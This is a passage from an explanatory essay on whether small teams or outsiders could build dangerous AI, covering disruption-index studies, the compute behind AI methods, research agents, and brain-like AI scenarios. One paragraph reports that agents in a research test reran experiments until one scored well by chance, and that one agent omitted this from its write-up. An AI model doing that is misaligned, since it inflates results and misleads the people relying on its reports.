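Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice the results. Disruptive papers were also more likely to end up among the least cited. Wu and colleagues suggest that failure does more harm to large teams because they need steady funding and success. Wu and colleagues cite Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* in support, so their explanation is not independent evidence for Christensen's.

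Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute offered another explanation to The Conversation. An unconventional idea may start with a few people and attract money and staff only once it looks promising. If so, team size would depend on the idea's age, and keeping a team small would not make it more original. Comparing papers by the same person does not rule this out, because one researcher can join some projects early and others late.

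### Citations, markets and danger

*D* measures citation patterns, so a high score does not show disruption in Christensen's sense. The small disk drives could have displaced larger ones without anyone publishing a paper, and the 1987 physics model had no incumbent to displace.

*D* also doesn't measure how powerful a result is. A paper cited only once gets the maximum score if no later paper, including the one that cites it, cites its sources. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) discuss two landmark genetics papers in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, by more than 200 authors, scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%. If a lab made an AI system dangerous by enlarging a known design, the paper describing it would probably get a low score too, because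 later researchers would keep citing the original design.

Team size here means the number of names on a paper or patent, so three inventors at one of the world's largest firms count as a small team. This count excludes everyone who built the equipment they used. Wu and colleagues looked separately at the five companies that owned the most patents and found that there, too, disruption broadly fell as teams grew.

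### Long reference lists and missing ones

A paper's *D* can change with the length of its reference list even if its contribution to science stays the same. Suppose the paper in the example above had one more source on its list, a popular one. Three of the ten papers that cited only the focal paper also cite this source, as do 80 papers that had no previous connection to the focal paper. Alternatively, suppose a database has lost the reference list entirely.

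| Recorded reference list | *n*ᵢ | *n*ⱼ | *n*ₖ | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| One popular source added | 7 | 8 | 85 | −0.01 |
| List missing from the database | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In all three cases, the same 15 papers cite the focal paper.

Reference lists have grown, from an average of 7 references per *Nature* article in 1970 to 51 in 2020, according to Petersen and colleagues. They argue that the resulting growth in citations, which they call citation inflation, pushes *D* towards zero over time. Teams have also grown, so a comparison that ignores citation inflation could blame large teams for a fall in *D* caused by longer reference lists.

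To test the effect of longer reference lists outside a simulation, Petersen and colleagues used articles from the journal *PNAS*, which began publishing some in a longer online format in 2011. The longer articles had 39% more references on average but were otherwise much like the rest. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the entire difference.

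Petersen and colleagues then examined 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, accounting for references and citations. Disruption rose slightly with team size, but the difference between 2 authors and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. They also objected that Wu and colleagues mostly reported percentiles, which make tiny differences look large. The 2019 study's figures support this objection. Review articles had a mean *D* of −0.0009, at the 46th percentile, and the original research they reviewed had a mean of 0.0008, at the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1 therefore corresponded to 31 percentile points. Percentiles exaggerate the effect but did not create it, since Wu and colleagues also found a decline in the raw scores.

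Missing reference lists affected a related study, in which Park and colleagues (2023) reported that science and technology were becoming less disruptive over time. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found that a plotting error had hidden nearly a million papers with a disruption score of exactly 1. In a similar database, 97% of such papers had no recorded references, but when Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of the original papers, 93% did have references. Without these entries, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost disappeared.

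Holst and colleagues did not test the effect of team size. Missing reference lists would distort the 2019 finding on team size only if they were more common for some team sizes than for others. This is plausible, since editorials and comments often have few references and probably few authors, but the plotting error alone is no reason to reject the finding.

### Three hundred and twenty models

Wu and two co-authors answered Petersen in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). Petersen had counted only citations from a paper's first five years, which puts small teams at a disadvantage if their work takes longer to catch on. Using Petersen's model, Lin and colleagues reproduced the positive effect of team size at five years, but the effect turned negative with a window of ten years or more. They found the same reversal when they followed a single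 group of papers from 2005 for five years and then twenty.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which choices produced the disagreement. They ran 320 models, covering every combination of the two sides' methods and five versions of the index. They limited the sample to 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005 whose references were all in the database. Most of these papers were in biology and medicine. Team size had a statistically significant negative effect in 222 models and a significant positive one in 38.

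Leibel and Bornmann then kept only the models they could justify, which were those that compared papers by the same author, controlled for citations and used a window of at least ten years. Of these 60 models, 58 showed a significant negative effect of team size on disruption, and none showed a significant positive one. This supports Wu and colleagues on the direction of the effect, but its size was very small. On average, going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with a gap of 30% of a standard deviation between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth.

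Leibel and Bornmann ran the models both with and without a control for the length of the reference list, because they saw no good way to choose. Length may be a nuisance, as Petersen argues, and ignoring it would then leave the bias in. But someone with a radically new idea may have little earlier work to cite. In that case a short list is part of what makes small teams disruptive, and controlling for length would remove some of the real effect. Their example is a 2005 paper with only six references, which introduced the *h*-index, a popular measure of a scientist's output.

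Their result is about averages, while the sixfold gap between one author and ten in the 2019 study is about the most disruptive 5%. The extremes matter more for rare breakthroughs. A tiny average effect is compatible with a large gap at the extremes, but papers with short reference lists can also reach an extreme score most easily.

### The dispute in 2026

In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the reported link between small teams and disruption was backwards. They studied 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references. They then randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. With this adjustment, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted citations over 2 years or 30. The length of the citation window therefore can't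 fully explain the disagreement over team size.

However, the deletion may overcorrect. A paper with only 15 references usually cites the work it most depends on, but a paper with 40 references, cut to 15 at random, has probably lost that citation. Later papers that cited both the focal paper and that earlier work will then seem to cite only the focal paper, which raises its *D*. The procedure does this only to papers by teams of two or more. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references raises scores, and they present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index rather than an estimate of cause and effect.

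They also proposed a new measure, which calculates *D* separately for each source and averages the results. On this measure, the mean rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the measure on six collections of work that experts had recognised as important, such as Nobel Prize papers. It ranked a recognised paper above an ordinary one 94% to 98% of the time. The standard index did so 73% of the time for Nobel papers and only 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, which is worse than chance.

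Wu and two colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), which showed that the new measure gives nearly every important paper a positive score. Of 511 Nobel papers, 107 had a negative *D*, and 106 of those scored positive on the new measure. The sodium condensate paper went from −0.55 in their data to +0.61.

The reason is in the arithmetic. If *N* later papers cite the focal paper, *a* of them also cite a given source, and *b* others cite only the source, then the score for that source is

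*d* = (*N* − 2*a*) / (*N* + *b*).

If 1,000 papers cite the focal paper and only 100 have ever cited the source, *a* cannot exceed 100 and *d* cannot fall below 0.8. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones pull the average up. A very highly cited paper will therefore tend to score well whatever its relationship to earlier research. Prize-winning papers are usually highly cited, so the new measure's success at finding them is weak evidence that it detects disruption. Large teams also get more citations, which could produce at least some of their advantage on the measure.

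Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that those by several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be in the bottom 5% for *D*. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing work. But the comparison leaves out the top of the distribution, which is needed to test the claim that small teams disrupt. The two sides also disagree about how *D* varies with the number of references. Huang and Xie report that it falls steeply as lists grow to about 30 references, whereas Lin and colleagues see no consistent trend among teams of the same size.

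Neither side has shown that team size has a large effect once reference lists are taken into account. Leibel and Bornmann's small negative estimate seems the most reasonable for the natural sciences and medicine, though the 2026 dispute makes even its direction less certain.

### Papers on AI

The 2019 result is weakest in computer science, the field that matters most here. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, but Wu and colleagues' database of papers covered only journals. That may be why computer science was an exception, or the pattern may really be different there.

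*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to AI conference papers. All-industry teams had an average *D* 42% higher than all-academic teams. Liang and colleagues suggest that companies more often propose new designs that make earlier ones obsolete. Academic teams combined ideas from more unusual sources, a common measure of novelty. Larger teams got more citations and scored higher on novelty.

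If these figures are right, the more disruptive AI papers tend to come from companies, which does not fit well with the expectation that they come from poorly funded outsiders. But "industry" includes start-ups as well as large companies, and Liang and colleagues did not adjust the gap in *D* for team size. Since averages of *D* are usually close to zero, a 42% gap may also be very small in absolute terms.

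The index may work badly for AI. Huang and Xie tested it on papers that had won computer science awards for lasting influence, and it ranked them above ordinary papers 55% of the time, little better than chance. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) points out that AI researchers share drafts online, so ideas spread within months, and that rejected papers often stay in circulation. Methods developed for decades of journal articles may not suit such a field. The index also can't measure methods that companies keep secret, because there are no citations to count.

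### Small teams and outsiders

The argument's first premise is about outsiders and the projects that incumbents underfund. Even if Wu and colleagues are entirely right, their findings are about team size and do not establish that premise. Their small teams include employees of the largest companies. Much of their evidence also comes from people who worked in both small and large teams, and joining a smaller team does not make someone an outsider.

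Wu and colleagues found that among papers that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. They suggest that cautious reviewers may favour safe proposals, or that researchers may write proposals to suit those reviewers. Either behaviour would resemble that of the disk drive companies' middle managers, who backed products their best customers already wanted. Alternatively, researchers with safer ideas may apply for more grants, and the data cannot separate this explanation from the others.

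James Evans, who co-wrote the study, advised funders in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* to act like venture capitalists and support many small, largely disconnected projects, most of which will fail. A large AI lab could follow this advice by giving several small teams their own computing budgets and leaving them alone. The finding favours outsiders only if large labs are unable or unwilling to do that, and counting authors cannot show whether they are.

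## What it takes to invent and exploit a new AI method

A researcher who leaves a large lab can still work in a small team, but without the lab's computers. Outsiders can therefore invent new AI methods only if the experiments need little enough computing. Many important methods did come from experiments that needed surprisingly little, though getting the full benefit of a method often takes far more computing than finding it.

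### The cost of the experiments

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worries about advanced AI. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he estimated how much computing went into developing 36 methods for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. He chose methods that the developers of two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used, so the list excludes widely cited ideas that were never adopted. For each method, he added up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it and noted how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

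The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, including the trial versions in which the inventors changed one part at a time. The inventors used a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which at full speed would have needed five and a half days to run them all. One H100, a chip many labs were using by 2023, could do the same work in about eleven hours. OpenAI used 7,500 times as much compute to train GPT-3 three years after the paper.

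| Method | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| PTD-P, a scheme for splitting training across thousands of chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run a transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on how large a model to train | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not known |
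| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to look several words ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | Not known |

Barnett then asked how many of the methods researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. If they had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, they could have developed about half. A cap of eight H100s gives about the same result, though it still allows a lot of compute. Eight H100s running at full speed for a year could perform 2.5 × 10²³ operations, nearly enough to train GPT-3.

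Nine of the 36 methods took almost no training. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. But some of the nine required a lot of hardware for a short time. An outsider without access to thousands of chips cannot test a scheme for coordinating them.

The methods a small group could have developed tend to be the older ones. Among methods that needed real training runs, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold. Computing gets only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so a group with a fixed budget falls behind by nearly a factor of two annually. All eight 2024 methods on the list used more compute than training GPT-2 did, and multi-token prediction used more than training GPT-3 did. Barnett projects that if the trend continues to 2028, the median new method of this kind will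 take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the median hardware will be around 1,000 H100s.

Some of this growth may reflect how much hardware researchers had rather than how much they needed. Groups with more ran bigger experiments, and a group with less would probably run smaller ones and abandon bad ideas sooner.

But published papers leave out most of the failures. If the transformer's inventors used nine times as much compute on ideas that did not work, the total would be 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, still well below GPT-2's compute. If they used 99 times as much, the total would be about twice GPT-2's. Barnett's totals also exclude the earlier research behind each method, most later tests of the method in large models, and everything companies keep secret. He calls the totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

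### Who invented the methods

Outsiders could have afforded many of these experiments, but companies did most of them. In Barnett's classification, 29 of the 36 methods came from industry and seven from universities. This resembles the disk drive industry, where established firms were first to introduce both the cheap recording codes and the expensive heads. However, "industry" includes some young companies, and developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, invented five of the 17 methods listed for its model.

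In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared individual companies. They took a list of methods from a survey of the field, found the earliest paper on each, and recorded which of the ten largest publicly documented language models used the method. Methods from Google's labs appeared most often, even with its subsidiary DeepMind counted separately. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by those of Meta and DeepMind. Large companies built most of these models and presumably knew their own methods best, so the counts may exaggerate their lead. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that outsiders invent methods and large labs merely copy them.

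Outsiders do sometimes contribute new methods. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest produced Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights, which the developers of the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 then adopted. The contest let participants find a good idea with little compute, but only developers with large computers could use it to build a frontier model.

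### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in compute-equivalent gain. A method with a gain of 10 needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, but found that larger computers had contributed even more to performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a gain of several-fold a year, possibly more than tenfold, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions can move an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

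If small groups enjoyed the whole gain, they could soon do almost anything large labs had recently done. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by looking for the methods responsible. They trained small transformers and removed or replaced one modern component at a time (ablation). Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Combined with the step from an older design to the transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, the total stayed below 100.

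Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory) network, reads text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolated a 352-fold gain from the transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023.

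The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule about model size. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model and less for more data. Researchers at DeepMind found in the Chinchilla study that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 budgets, this correction contributed a factor of 3.7 and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. Multiplied by the factor from the first scale-dependent change, these give a total of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

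A gain can grow with scale if two methods improve at different rates. Suppose that a model's error, above some minimum that no method can remove, is proportional to *C*^(−α) with the old method and *C*^(−β) with the new one, where *C* is training compute and β is larger than α. The compute-equivalent gain is then proportional to *C*^(1 − α/β), with *C* standing for the compute the old method would have needed. Take an exponent of one quarter and a gain of 10 at the smallest scale:

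| Compute with the old method | Gain | Compute with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10²⁰ | 100 | 10¹⁸ |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 10²¹ |

Suppose a new method lets a small group with 10¹⁸ FLOP do what used to take 10²⁰, and a large lab with 10²¹ do what used to take 10²⁴. These round numbers are invented, but they are close to the transformer's estimated gains. Both benefit, but the small group falls further behind. The lab has a thousand times as much compute as the group, but its advantage is now ten thousandfold when measured by the compute the old method would have needed.

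The amount of compute needed to find a method does not determine how much the method is worth. DeepMind's experiments for the Chinchilla study took about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer's and led to a much smaller gain. They needed so much because the question was about large models, and Kaplan's earlier rule was wrong partly because his experiments had been too small. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even look worse than the existing one in a small test and better in a large one. An outsider who can run only small tests could invent such a method and discard it.

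All this is extrapolated from experiments in which the largest transformers had 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. The gap between transformers and LSTMs might also shrink if researchers spent as many years tuning large LSTMs as they have spent on transformers. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling exponents by 25% either way. But the analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which has since become a large part of training.

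Barnett concludes that caps on compute would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress unless they were very tight, while Gundlach and colleagues think that such limits might slow it substantially. These findings can be reconciled, because Barnett counted the published experiments behind each method, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the methods help at different scales. A cap might let researchers keep inventing methods but prevent anyone from discovering which ones matter most.

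For public safety, the absolute level of performance matters more than who benefits most. If a dangerous capability required 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method in the table, it would require 10²¹ with the new one. Eight H100s could supply that in under two days, so many more groups could afford the capability.

### AI agents as research staff

A firm with a dozen researchers might try to make up for its size with AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents can do a research project from start to finish. They asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for improving a model after pretraining, and gave each agent 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which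 a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either agent to have seen it.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older methods. But Sol's method slowed training, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, although they had noted in their own records that this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. A firm that relies on such agents needs people to check their work, and a small firm has few people to spare.

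Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still did not match its score. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

The test is demanding, however. SDPO was a success that its inventors chose to publish, and an average human team with the same budget might not have matched it either. Owen and Bye used only one research problem, and they call recent progress exceptionally fast. Agents do better at the everyday work of a research organisation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning projects and designing graphics, and graded them as they would human staff. The best two models scored 65% on average.

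For now, the agents' main limitation seems to be the quality of their research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which examines agents that write entire research papers, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. This could change as agents improve. Suppose that people spend a share *s* of a project on work that agents can do *k* times faster, and the rest waiting for experiments to run. The whole project then becomes

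1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times faster. If *s* is one half and *k* is 4, which is roughly how much more productive Anthropic's staff said its Mythos Preview model made them, the project speeds up 1.6 times. Even infinitely fast agents could only double its speed. After that, the way to go faster is to run more experiments at once, which takes more chips.

The agents also need chips, so they could replace a large staff for a company with plenty of money and few employees, like some neolabs, but they would do less for a group short of both money and staff. Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by designing smaller experiments, and good agents might do that better than people. But small experiments are the most likely to miss a gain that appears only at scale.

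### Faster pretraining at OpenAI

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss record of OpenAI, a lab that has both agents and chips. The loss is reported as log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, here from OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027, as one already has in mathematics.

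In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published scores, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. All three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do.

Agents might have caused the acceleration, but OpenAI might also have been catching up after a slow period. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model in early 2026 as the result of two years of research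 coming together. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then caught up with larger training runs. The jump would then partly reflect how slow the preceding years had been.

The measure also has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, released a similar curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and pointed out that pretraining loss does not capture what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers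 hypothesised in December that models may differ in how well they use longer answers.

Other signs of acceleration are just as hard to attribute to agents. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their rate of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain the first change. Both companies may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Todd similarly concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

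Agents may have sped up OpenAI's pretraining, but they would have done so at a company with an enormous supply of chips. If the cause was larger training runs instead, compute mattered even more. Either way, a small group that wants to compete in language models has little reason for encouragement.

### A new paradigm on a gaming chip

None of these costs would apply to the brain-like AI that Byrnes describes in *Foom and Doom 1*. He bases his case on the human cortex, a sheet of brain tissue with about 100 million repeating units of broadly similar structure. The same tissue learns languages, mathematics and how to steer a robot. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which must also describe the rest of the body. Byrnes infers that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple and that somebody will eventually find it, probably in 5 to 25 years.

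Several readers of the essay were not convinced. One suspected that the brain builds parts of its algorithm as it develops, in ways that a count of genes does not reveal. Another noted that several alternatives to the transformer have matched it without doing much better, which might suggest that something other than the design limits them all. A third replied that the limit could be the overall approach, since the alternatives all share it. The cortex is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that people are close to finding it or that it would run well on chips made for something else.

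Byrnes estimates that training would take a thousand times less compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten H100s could perform the resulting 2 × 10²² operations in about 23 days at full speed, which roughly fits his guess of a couple of weeks. He acknowledges that training might take many months on a single gaming chip, but expects researchers to use something like ten H100s instead.

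Byrnes's figure could be wrong by a factor of ten without much changing the number of capable groups. One reader estimated the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 15 times Byrnes's figure. The reader put its price at about $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 five years later, which thousands of organisations could afford.

Memory could be a bigger obstacle. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and another reader suggested treating each as one parameter. At one byte per parameter, storing them would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s. A well-funded start-up could afford that many, but a hobbyist could not. Nobody knows whether an artificial system would need a parameter for every connection, and Byrnes's estimate of tens of thousands of actors depends on the answer.

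Byrnes also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, estimates that a similar step would take millions of person-years. He thinks the two cases differ because language models acquire human knowledge by imitation, while a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Such a system would look useless for a long time, and by the time it could do valuable work, it would have most of what it needed to surpass people. He compares it to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself and passed the level of skilled humans with little extra effort.

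Barnett's list partly supports this. Nine of its 36 methods are for spreading a training run across many chips, and a system that fits on ten chips would hardly need them. But a board game has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaZero could get perfect feedback on millions of games. Feedback in research and business is slower and less reliable, and a brain-like AI might face obstacles there that AlphaZero didn't.

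### Small projects in a crowded field

People who study AI risk have argued about small projects since long before ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expected that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. In 2008 he debated this with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that intelligence depends on many separate improvements, and that groups would copy or trade these, so no single team would get far enough ahead to take over the world.

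Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, later made a related argument about crowded fields. If a goal is obviously valuable, many people will try many ways to reach it. In fields with a lot of people and money, most progress is gradual, because somebody has usually found each easy gain before it can grow into a large jump. Christiano saw no good reason for AI to be an exception, but after debating Yudkowsky in 2021, he still put the chance of a world like the one Yudkowsky imagined at 10% to 20%.

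One critic objected that the argument depends on how the field is defined. Flight was a fairly crowded field in 1903 if it includes balloons and airships, but few people were working on heavier-than-air machines. Similarly, AI as a whole is extremely crowded, but research on brain-like learning algorithms may not be. Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to catch up. In an important field, people notice the new approach and invest heavily in it before it takes the lead. Outsiders can then watch it catch up, so advances that seem sudden are mostly projects that their developers kept private for a while.

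Byrnes's scenario avoids this reply only if the new approach stays unimpressive until almost the end. Otherwise investors would notice it early, and the small group would either become a large one or face large competitors. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely become possible years before anybody finds them, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem open since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. He argues that money and attention do not guarantee that somebody finds an elegant idea quickly.

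The last example is out of date, because mathematicians now have a proof, obtained with AI in November 2026. Byrnes expected language models to remain a research tool like any other and not become researchers themselves. If they can find deep ideas that people have missed for generations, they might also find the learning algorithm he has in mind, and the labs with the best models and the most chips to run them would have a head start. However, a theorem is easier to check than a new kind of AI, and Owen and Bye's agents did poorly when they had to run experiments.

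Christiano's argument is stronger about who would succeed first than about how many groups could follow. In a crowded field, large labs would probably notice a promising approach and might overtake its inventors. But once the method was public, tens of thousands of groups could train a system that needs ten chips. Byrnes's number therefore depends on someone publishing or leaking the method. He thinks publication is likely because the researchers he worries about post their papers and code online. A large lab that found the algorithm first might keep it secret, and Byrnes thinks a group with a big lead could slow down and test for some months.

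### Evidence to look for

The clearest sign that Byrnes is right would be a system that learns language or programming on a few chips without imitating huge amounts of human text. A theory of the cortex that yields a working simulation would also count, as would a new design that beats the transformer by a growing margin even among small models. Byrnes says simulations of the cortex have so far produced only toy models.

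He says a language model will never found a company without human help and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue. If one did, he would be wrong about language models. Dangerous AI could then be built without a new paradigm, and the cost of training language models would be a better guide to how many groups could build it. A run of new designs that again only match the transformer would be weaker evidence that he is wrong.

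Barnett's study could be repeated with the language models of 2026. If half of the newest methods still fit on eight H100s, small groups can still invent them. If the typical method takes hundreds of chips, as his trend implies, small groups are losing that ability, unless researchers are using large computers just because they have them. The NanoGPT speedrun helps with this question because every contestant uses the same small machine. One of Gundlach's collaborators has begun using it to measure progress at small scale, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

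Agents will be the hardest to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and expand their test, and its budget may be its most useful feature. If an agent could match a method like SDPO with 3,000 hours of computing, anyone with a few thousand dollars could do such research, whereas an agent that needed a thousand times as much computing would mostly help the labs that already have the chips.

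## How startups and outsiders have fared at the AI frontier

Newcomers have reached the frontier of AI several times, but none did so cheaply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, using a list Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies working without a university made 87 of them, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot made another 19 between them. Together with OpenAI, these companies, all founded in 2015 or later, made 38 of the 95.

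All five began as outsiders to the industry, but not all of them were small. A newcomer's success also doesn't prove that an incumbent had underfunded the same idea. Google comes closest to Christensen's account of an incumbent, though even its reasons were mixed.

### Google and OpenAI

Google, the incumbent, led a sustaining innovation by quickly using the transformer to improve search for its existing customers. By October 2019, a transformer called BERT was helping Google Search interpret about one in ten English-language queries in the United States.

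Google was much slower with chatbots. Like Seagate with its 3.5-inch prototypes, it had the technology first but let another company bring it to market. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a transformer that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public try it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused because Meena did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years after the Meena paper.

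People who worked at Google have given several reasons for the delay. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google had to be more careful than a startup because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said at Stanford in 2025 that the company had invested too little after the transformer paper and had been afraid to release chatbots because they say dumb things. David Luan, who worked on language models at OpenAI and then at Google, blamed the way Google's Brain laboratory allocated computing time. Researchers received credits, and anyone who wanted a very large training run had to persuade many colleagues to give up theirs, while OpenAI's leaders could commit most of their chips to one model.

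Google also stood to lose money. Its parent company's chairman, John Hennessy, said in early 2023 that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. People who get a direct answer also have less reason to click the advertisements that pay for the search engine.

Luan and Brin thus support the premise that resource allocation held Google back, but they do not describe Christensen's mechanism, because Google's customers had not said they had no use for a chatbot. Hennessy's point is closer to cannibalisation, which Igami found to be a major factor in disk drives, and Dean's concern about reputation is a separate explanation. All four were speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded, when it was easy to see which project had deserved more money.

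OpenAI was an outsider to the search business and had only about 375 employees in early 2023, but it had access to large amounts of computing power. In a 2018 email that OpenAI later published, co-founder Elon Musk told the other founders that even several hundred million dollars would be too little: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 AI chips.

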